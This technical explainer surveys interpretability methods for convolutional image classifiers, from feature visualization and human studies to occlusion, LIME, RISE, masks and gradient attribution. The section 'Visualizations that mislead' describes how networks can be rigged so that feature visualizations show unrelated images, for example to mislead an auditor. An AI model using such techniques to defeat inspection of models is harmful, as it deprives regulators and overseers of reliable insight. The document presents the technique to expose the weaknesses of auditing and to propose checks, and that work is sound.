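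In a deep network, plain gradient ascent tends to produce noise that activates the unit but is meaningless to people. Later methods therefore shift and rotate the image slightly as they optimize it, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. The best-known version, by Chris Olah and colleagues (2017), can also produce several different images for the same channel.

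These additions make the pictures easier to read, but they also give the designer more influence over them. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*, write that noise and unclear patterns in the earlier class visualizations leave room for confirmation bias. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* describes subjectivity as a major limitation of visualization in general, because the inventors of a method typically judge its pictures themselves.

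### Reading the beak channel

Suppose a viewer applies these methods to the second channel of the small network. The strongest patches all show straight beaks, and the synthetic image is full of long, straight shapes. The feature map for the spoonbill photograph is [0, 2; 0, 0]. The viewer can reasonably conclude that the channel detects straight beaks and that the photograph has one in its top right.

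To explain why the network chose "spoonbill", the viewer also needs the final layer's weights. With these weights, the beak adds 1 to the spoonbill's logit, the body adds 2 and the water adds 1. The beak supplies only a quarter of the logit of 4, but it also lowers the flamingo's logit by 1, so it accounts for the spoonbill's entire lead of 2. If the channel's weights for all three classes were zero, the beak would have no effect on the prediction, but the patches, the synthetic image and the feature map would look the same.

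Looking only at the most active channel can give the wrong explanation for a prediction, as Zeiler and Fergus found. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to the text on the car, but when they covered parts of the photograph with a grey square, the classifier was most sensitive to covering the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the correct class depended on the dog.

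Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas use "model interpretation" to mean finding out what a network has learned, and "model explanation" to mean justifying one prediction for one input. By these definitions, most indirect explanations are interpretations. Inferring an explanation from an interpretation is fairly easy for the small network, where a single multiplication connects each channel's average to a logit. It is harder for an early channel in a deep network, which influences the output through many later layers rather than a single weight.

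### Tests with people

Feature visualizations became popular before anyone had measured whether they help. Supporters preferred them to photographs because an optimized image should contain only what causes a channel's response. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a set of photographs can't show which of the two the channel responds to.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the method of Olah and colleagues on Inception V1, a 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw images that activate a channel strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic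 images and 92% with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the channel. The photographs also made people more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any examples, accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave similar results, 72% with nine synthetic images of each kind and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues also compared channels chosen for clear visualizations with randomly chosen ones and found no significant difference, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

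Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, so the accuracies are closer to an upper bound than to what someone would achieve with typical images.

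Because this experiment didn't directly test the argument about eyes and faces, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed one that did. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes rather than whole faces should do well at this.

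The study had 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one type of example. Accuracy was 60% with no examples and about 67% with synthetic images. It was between 66% and 67% with strongly activating photographs, with blurred photographs that kept only the key region in focus, and with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Synthetic images helped a little, but they had no clear advantage over the other types of example, even on a task that should have favoured them.

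Both experiments used a single old network. Larger ones might have been easier to understand, because a network with more channels has less need to store several features in one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two photographs for 767 units from nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for every model. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every model on which the study compared the two. It left out synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make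 them. The 80% score also overstates how well people understood the units, since Zimmermann and colleagues report that it dropped sharply when they made the test photographs less extreme.

### Visualizations that mislead

People can misread accurate feature visualizations, and the visualizations themselves can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with how the networks normally behave.

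Their "fooling circuit" exploits the fact that synthetic images look different from photographs at every stage of the optimization. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They train a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connect the units roughly like this, where k is a very large number:

- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
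- A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but visualizing it produces a picture of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of Inception V1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations of units show the *Mona Lisa*.

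A second technique needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds any that a photograph produces. With these units, all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Such sabotage requires access to the model, and Geirhos and colleagues say it may rarely be a realistic threat. It matters most for audits, where a company could show a regulator a network manipulated to produce harmless-looking visualizations. For ordinary networks, they propose a sanity check. If a visualization of "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same channels as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity layer by layer in an unmodified Inception V1, on a scale where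 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

They also proved a more general result. Suppose someone knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. For an arbitrary neural network, this doesn't guarantee that they can tell even whether another image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, one unit could respond with 1 to beaks and 0 to reeds, and another with 1 to beaks and 0.9 to reeds. Both have the same maximum, so activation maximization could return the same picture for both. The proof only rules out a guarantee, and a trained network may behave better than the worst case. The participants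 who scored 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment were clearly getting some information from the pictures.

Supporters of feature visualization had already conceded part of this. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended looking at dataset examples as well. Some supporters favour studying a network at length, as a natural scientist would, and making claims that others can try to refute. On this view, a visualization is a source of hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They call the pictures useful and recommend them for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

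Adding photographs is sensible but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the 2021 experiment, combining photographs with synthetic images worked no better than using either alone, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that a model's builder can manipulate the top-activating photographs too. A stronger check is to change the feature in new images and see whether the activation changes as expected.

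### Channels with several meanings

Methods that look for a channel's strongest response work poorly on polysemantic channels, such as Hesse and colleagues' clock-and-cauliflower channel. Suppose a channel's activations for clocks lie between 8 and 10 and those for cauliflowers between 6 and 7. The nine strongest patches will all show clocks, and an engineer will label the channel a clock detector. Activation maximization would probably also produce only a clock, because it too searches for the highest activation. A simple precaution is to display images from several levels of activation, not only the highest.

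An early attempt to separate such meanings was the explanatory graph, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar count among the indirect methods. It gives each filter several nodes, one for each object part the filter detects, and connects nodes in neighbouring layers if their parts tend to appear together in a consistent arrangement. For example, a node for beaks might be connected to a node for heads. The graph therefore forms a hierarchy of parts. A feature may also be spread over several channels. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) presents Net2Vec, a method for finding the combinations of units that encode a given concept.

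Sparse autoencoders, which recent work uses on vision models, don't require a list of concepts in advance. They are trained on a layer's activations for many images, while the original network stays fixed. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of non-negative numbers z, most of which should be zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its number in z. In the simplest version, training minimizes

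‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second makes it costly to use many units or large values.

In a layer with two channels, a clock might produce the activations (5, 0) and a cauliflower (3, 4), so the first channel responds to both. If the autoencoder has three directions available, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), it can rebuild the cauliflower's activations exactly as either 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the third, or 5 times the second. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using two directions and 0.5 for using one. The training objective therefore favours a single unit for cauliflowers, and the clock gets a different one, with the direction (1, 0). Two channels can thus yield three separate features.

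The penalty also makes the reconstruction approximate. Reducing the cauliflower unit from 5 to 4.95 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, so the best reconstruction is (2.97, 3.96) instead of (3, 4). Such errors are small in this example, but a real layer has many channels, and the rest of the network computes its output from the altered activations. This causes the accuracy loss that Bağcı and colleagues measured in 2026 and that their method, DUNE, avoids. Hesse and colleagues' 2025 method splits existing channels without an autoencoder, but someone first has to identify a channel to split.

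Researchers usually name these cleaner autoencoder units by looking at the images that activate them most, so the precautions for ordinary channels apply here too. Borowski and colleagues tested whether a person who has seen a unit's top images can predict its response to a new one. The score that Bağcı and colleagues used to compare units doesn't measure this. Even if a unit responded only to straight beaks, the viewer still wouldn't know how much the beak contributed to the label "spoonbill".

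## Direct explanations by covering parts of the image

One way to find out how much the beak contributed to the label "spoonbill" is to cover the beak and compare the network's scores for that label before and after. Methods that work this way are usually called perturbation methods. They differ in which parts of the image they cover together and in how they turn the resulting scores into a heat map.

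### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the simplest version, occlusion, alongside their deconvnet. A program places a grey square over one corner of the image, records the class score, moves the square by a fixed step and repeats this until it has covered every part of the image. The importance of a position r is the drop in the score f:

drop(r) = f(x) − f(x with r covered).

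A negative drop means covering the area raised the score, so the area counted against the class. Zeiler and Fergus mapped both the probability of the correct class and the most probable label for each position of the square. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the label was "pomeranian" for most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

The user has to choose the size of the square, how far it moves at each step, and what fills it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image, this gives 21 positions across and 21 down, which takes 441 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image.

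The size of the square affects the result as well as the amount of computation. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, chose 10-pixel windows as a compromise. Much larger windows gave blurred maps. They were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the pattern of pixels for and against the class was hard to interpret. In the small network, a square one cell wide lowers the spoonbill logit by 1 over the beak and by 0.5 over either half of the water. A rectangle that covers both water cells lowers it by 1, so the water looks as important as the beak.

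### Logit or probability

Suppose that covering a region sets its cells to zero in all three feature maps. The scores are then:

| Covered region | Spoonbill logit | Flamingo logit | Fox logit | Spoonbill probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.879 |
| Body | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.844 |
| Beak | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.498 |
| Water (both cells) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.867 |

Covering the body lowers the spoonbill logit most, from 4 to 2, but the spoonbill probability falls only from 0.879 to 0.844, because the flamingo logit falls just as much. Covering the beak lowers the spoonbill logit only to 3, but it also raises the flamingo logit to 3, so the spoonbill probability drops to 0.498. The most important region is therefore the body if we measure the logit and the beak if we measure the probability.

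Zintgraf and colleagues found the same contrast in AlexNet. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps based on their logits looked similar, since the same features support all three, but maps based on the softmax output differed, and the ears distinguished the predicted kind from the other two.

Both measures are valid. The logit shows what the network counts as evidence for a spoonbill, while the probability shows what made it prefer "spoonbill" to the other classes. Anyone comparing two heat maps should therefore check that both use the same measure. Zeiler and Fergus used probabilities, as do the original versions of LIME and RISE, but some later methods use logits.

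### LIME

Occlusion covers one area at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice. If a photograph shows two spoonbills, covering either one may hardly change the prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, covers random combinations of regions instead:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
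2. The program switches a random selection of superpixels off by greying them out, and records the classifier's probability f(z) for the altered image z. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are on. It repeats this step many times.
3. Each sample gets a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original image and the altered one. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
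4. The program fits a linear model g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … by minimizing Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². To keep the explanation short, it first selects K superpixels with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for images.

The coefficients are the explanation. A positive one means that the superpixel supports the class.

The small network has three regions, each either visible or covered, which makes eight combinations. The table above gives the probability of spoonbill for four of them: 0.488 with only the body visible, 0.665 with only the beak, 0.468 with only the water, and 0.333 with everything covered. Fitting a linear model with a constant term to all eight combinations, equally weighted, gives coefficients of 0.37 for the beak, 0.11 for the body and 0.08 for the water.

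These numbers depend on how the samples are weighted. If σ is so small that only the least altered images matter, the coefficients approach the drops from occlusion, which are 0.38, 0.04 and 0.01. A fit to the four most heavily covered images gives the body 0.15. The beak always has the largest coefficient, but the body's varies by a factor of about four. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the weighting makes LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but the user still has to choose σ. The coefficients also depend on the segmentation. If the beak and the body fall into the same superpixel, they share one coefficient, and taking more samples won't separate them.

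Such an explanation can't capture some kinds of behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A linear model may also fit badly when regions interact, but the user can measure its error on the samples and report it with the explanation.

LIME takes one forward pass per sample. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 samples, the setting in the published code. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network with LIME took about ten minutes.

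### The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people notice that it is bad. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

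The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background, and the majority decided.

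| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. The flaw was also easy to see on a heat map, because snow occupies a separate part of the picture. If the classifier had relied on the colour of the fur, the heat map would have highlighted the animal and looked reasonable. The experiment supports using LIME to find out when a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image, but it didn't measure how often people would find subtler faults.

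### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) also covers random combinations, but it uses neither superpixels nor a fitted model. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average class score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks M₁, …, M_N, the estimate for pixel u is

S(u) = [f(x ⊙ M₁)M₁(u) + … + f(x ⊙ M_N)M_N(u)] / (N · E[M(u)]),

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel and E[M(u)] is the mask's average value at u. The heat map is thus a weighted sum of the masks, with the class scores as weights.

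To make a mask, RISE sets each cell of a 7×7 grid to 1 or 0 with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to 256×256 pixels and cuts out a 224×224 piece at a random offset. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges in the masked image. It also leaves intermediate values in the mask, which dim some pixels instead of covering them completely. The random offset keeps the grid from showing in the map.

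Averaging over the small network's eight combinations gives 0.81 for the beak, 0.68 for the body and 0.67 for the water. All three scores are high because even an irrelevant region would score 0.63, the average over all the masks. A region that counts against the class would get a score below 0.63 but still positive. The colours on a RISE map therefore show only relative importance. In this example, each region's score is 0.63 plus half its coefficient in the equally weighted LIME fit, so the two methods rank the regions identically.

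In a photograph of sheep, a ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and RISE's map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, though they didn't check this.

RISE requires a lot of computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and each mask needs its own forward pass. A 7×7 grid has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, possible patterns, so two runs use almost entirely different masks. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size. A coarse grid also can't isolate a small object.

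RISE remains in use because it works on any architecture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid as a control. If a method designed for a particular network does no better than RISE, its access to the network's internals has not made its explanations more faithful.

### Optimized masks

Random masks waste most of their passes on uninformative combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for the smallest area whose removal lowers the score. Their mask m is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it disappears, and the search minimizes

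λ Σ(1 − m(u)) + f(x altered by m).

The first term penalizes the covered area, and the second is the class's probability. This is called the deletion game. In the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest area that keeps the probability high when the rest of the image is covered.

On the small network, with λ = 0.1 per covered cell, the mask that minimizes the objective covers only the beak, giving 0.1 + 0.498 = 0.598. With λ = 0.01, covering all four cells gives 0.04 + 0.333 = 0.373, which is lower than for any other mask, so the "explanation" is the whole image.

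The search follows the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, so the user needs access to the network's gradients, despite the words "black boxes" in the paper's title. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

An optimizer can also exploit the network's weaknesses. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, which changed the prediction without removing the cup. They reduced such artefacts by learning a coarse 28×28 mask, penalizing abrupt changes in it and shifting the image slightly at random. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) shows a mask that made the network classify a photograph of an agama, a lizard, as a "limousine". The paper's remedy is to limit each activation to its value for the original photograph,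 so the masked image can't introduce new features. Because this method doesn't depend on smoothing, it allows finer masks.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes the need to balance area against score. It fixes the area, for example at 10% of the image, and finds the smooth mask of that size that keeps the logit highest. Repeating this for six areas from 5% to 80% shows how much of the image the network needs. At 1,600 steps per area, this takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, far more than the 2017 version.

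Masks found by optimization can vary between runs. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) searched for pixels whose blurring raises a class's score, and repeating the same optimization produced different masks.

### Selecting a subset of regions

Recent methods often search over whole regions instead of individual mask values. A greedy search starts with everything covered and uncovers the region that raises the score most, then repeats this with the remaining regions until it has ranked them all. For n regions this takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations, or 1,275 for 50 regions.

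On the small network, the search uncovers the beak first (from 0.333 to 0.665), then the body (to 0.867) and finally the water (to 0.879). The body adds 0.202 after the beak but would have added only 0.155 on its own. The standard guarantees for greedy search assume diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, which this example violates.

*Less is More* (2024) built its regions from an existing heat map, so its result depended on the quality of that map. In the extended version, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) use superpixels or an automatic segmentation model instead, and no longer assume that the objective is submodular. Their method, LIMA, combines the model's confidence with three other scores. It also ranks regions from both the most useful and the least useful end, which makes it 1.6 times as fast as plain greedy search. They report that interactions between regions become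 more complex in larger models and for wrong predictions, which makes attribution harder.

There may be more than one good subset. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for a small region retaining 90% of the original confidence, which would be 0.791 for the spoonbill. The beak and body (0.867) and the beak and water (0.844) both exceed this, so a user who sees only one of these pairs could wrongly conclude that the region missing from it is unnecessary.

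These methods also become less reliable on unfamiliar images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) tested them on data related to, but different from, the training data, such as another collection of bird photographs. The selected regions became fragmented and included irrelevant background, and the usual insertion and deletion scores dropped by up to 40%. They improved the results by adding an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but computing it requires gradients and access to the weights.

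### What to put in the covered area

All of these methods have to replace the covered pixels with something. As with the grey square on a medical scan, the resulting image is unlike the training images, so the score may change because the image looks unusual rather than because evidence is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier might label "balloon" because of its outline.

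This can go badly wrong in the small network. Suppose a grey square covers the body, and its straight edge activates the beak channel there with a value of 1. The spoonbill's logit falls to 2.5, but the flamingo's falls to −0.5, and the spoonbill's probability rises from 0.879 to 0.926. The heat map would then show the bird's body as evidence against "spoonbill".

A constant colour also favours regions that differ from it. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that a black fill makes bright pixels look important and can miss a dark dog. Users may not know which colour they have chosen. Multiplying a raw image by zero makes it black, but classifiers usually receive images after preprocessing that subtracts the average colour, and then zero means grey. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and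 Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that RISE implicitly uses such a constant fill if the program applies the masks after preprocessing.

Blurring avoids sharp edges and keeps the colours plausible, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it produced fewer artefacts than a constant colour or noise. But blurring removes less information. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings, so the score may hardly fall even if the area mattered.

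Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, object that blurred and noisy fills are still far from the training data. They use a generative model to fill the covered region with plausible content based on the rest of the image, and report more compact heat maps with fewer artefacts. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) also replaces the fills in existing perturbation methods with inpainting. Zintgraf and colleagues had already sampled replacement patches from a simpler statistical model of the surrounding pixels. With ten samples for each position of a 10-pixel window, a 224-pixel image requires about 460,000 evaluations, and their analyses took 20 to 70 minutes per image.

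With inpainting, the map shows which regions contain evidence that can't be predicted from the rest of the image. If the generative model is given a spoonbill's body, for example, it may paint a new beak onto it, and the score won't fall even though the network depends on the beak. Hsieh and colleagues add that the generative model has its own biases, and that a good one may not exist for every kind of image. Instead of removing a region, they search for the smallest change within it that alters the prediction. Such changes need no fill colour, but they are not natural either.

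No fill is neutral, so it is safer to run the method with two, such as grey and blur. If a region appears important with only one of them, its importance may be an artefact of the fill.

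## Direct explanations by tracing the output back to the pixels

Covering an image piece by piece takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, and the result depends on what fills the covered area. Someone with access to the network's gradients can instead work backwards from the class score. One backward pass gives every pixel a number without changing the image, but that number is hard to interpret.

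### Gradient maps

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is w·I + b. There, the size of a pixel's weight measures its influence on the score. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to a particular image I₀ its score behaves almost like a linear function:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The approximation only holds for small changes. Suppose a score is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the two pixels are 3 and 1. The score is 5 and the gradient is (2, −1). Lowering the first pixel to 2 reduces the score to 3, which matches the gradient's prediction. Lowering it to 0 would give −1 according to the gradient, but the actual score is 0 because the ReLU replaces negative values with 0.

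To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Bright pixels in the map show where a small change to the image would strongly raise or lower the score. The absolute value removes the gradient's sign, which is hard to interpret in photographs. As Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*, brightening a ball may help the network recognize it on a dark background and hinder it on a light one.

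These maps tend to mark the object. Simonyan and colleagues took the map's brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the darkest 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to outline the object. In a 2013 localization contest, the procedure had an error of 46.4% with five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions. The procedure's result is good for a network trained only on class labels, but the segmentation contributed to it, and finding the object doesn't prove that the map is faithful.

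### Sensitivity and contribution

In the small network, the gradient of the spoonbill logit is 0.5 for every cell of the body and beak maps and 0.25 for every cell of the water map, whatever the activations. A heat map of these gradients would be a uniform colour. (At the level of pixels, gradients do vary across an image, because different ReLUs are active in different places.)

Multiplying each gradient by the cell's activation gives a different picture:

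| Cell | Calculation | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Body, top left | 0.5 × 4 | 2 |
| Beak, top right | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Water, bottom left | 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 |
| Water, bottom right | 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

The values add up to the spoonbill logit. They also match how much the logit drops when each cell is covered, because the network is linear from the last feature maps onwards. The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the logit would change if a little more of a feature appeared at a position, while the product measures contribution, or how much of the present logit comes from that position. The logit is equally sensitive to the body and the beak, but the body contributes twice as much.

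The same multiplication works with pixels, and the products still add up to the logit if the network has only ReLUs and no biases. But a pixel with the value 0 always gets a contribution of 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If 0 encodes black, the ball can never appear on the map, even if the classifier recognizes it. Multiplication also copies the photograph's edges into the map, which makes the map look sharper than the gradient.

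### Three rules for passing a ReLU

Gradient maps are noisy, and two older methods produce cleaner pictures by changing what happens at each ReLU on the way back. Take four units with the inputs 3, −1, 2 and −4, which receive the gradients 2, 5, −6 and −1 from the layer above:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the forward pass | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Gradient from above | 2 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
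| Plain gradient passes on | 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient keeps a value if the unit was active. Deconvolution, the rule from Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, keeps a value if it is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions. *Striving for Simplicity* introduced it to block the signal from units that reduce the activation being visualized, and reported that it gave sharp pictures even in networks without max pooling, where deconvolution failed. The paper also acknowledges that neither modified rule computes a true gradient.

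Both modified rules produce a cleaner picture, but they delete unit 3, which was active and counted against the class. In the small network, the flamingo logit has a gradient of 0.5 for the body, −0.5 for the beak and 0.25 for the water. Guided backpropagation would drop the −0.5, so the map for "flamingo" would leave out the only evidence against that class. For the body and water, it would pass on the same values as for "spoonbill".

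Implementations of the two modified rules may also differ. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried two versions, one applying the rules to every ReLU and the other only to those in convolutional layers, so a report should state which version it used.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues investigated why the plain gradient is noisy. The network might really depend on scattered pixels, or the gradient might change so quickly between almost identical images that its value for any one image means little. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping the noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

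SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = [M(x + g₁) + … + M(x + gₙ)] / n,

where M is the gradient map and each g is random noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose a score is ReLU(x − 1) and the pixel x is 0.9. The gradient is 0, although the score starts to rise just beyond that point. With σ = 0.2, about 31% of the noisy copies exceed 1, and SmoothGrad gives 0.31. For a linear function, the average is the same as the plain gradient.

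Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and about 50 copies, after which they saw little change. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass. Judging by eye, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients in a random sample of 200 images. A more coherent map isn't necessarily more faithful, because smoothing hides scattered pixels even if the network does depend on them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies and still describes the origin of the noise as uncertain.

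### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be too small. For example, the gradient of the spoonbill's probability is only 0.105 for the beak cell. Multiplying gradients by activations gives 0.21 for the beak, 0.006 for the body and 0.004 for the water, or about 0.22 in total. But setting all the activations to zero would lower the probability by 0.55, from 0.88 to 0.33. This is called saturation, where a feature has a large overall effect but a small change to it no longer makes much difference.

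Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x̄ that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

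In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on this line. For the spoonbill's probability on the small network, with all activations at zero as the baseline, the attributions are 0.35 for the beak, 0.12 for the body and 0.08 for the water. These add up to 0.55, the full difference from the baseline. They are also close to the coefficients from the equally weighted LIME fit (0.37, 0.11 and 0.08), although LIME computes them very differently.

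That the attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x̄) is a property called completeness. For the logit, which is linear in the last feature maps, integrated gradients give the same 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 as gradient times activation. (A derivation for linear models in the paper by Adebayo and colleagues discussed below gives half the correct value, which would break completeness.)

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how the method divides it among the pixels depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets zero attribution, so a black baseline again hides black objects. Choosing a baseline is much the same problem as choosing a fill for covered regions.

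Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad satisfies this too, but layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the pixels rather than measuring how the score would change if the input changed. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units below it until all of it reaches the pixels. A map is conservative if the pixels' relevance adds up to the logit. Akhtar classifies LRP as an activation-based method because it relies on the activations of many layers.

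There are several rules for dividing the relevance. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, describe two that are in common use. The z⁺-rule, which they apply to all layers but the first, considers only positive weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺] Rⱼ.

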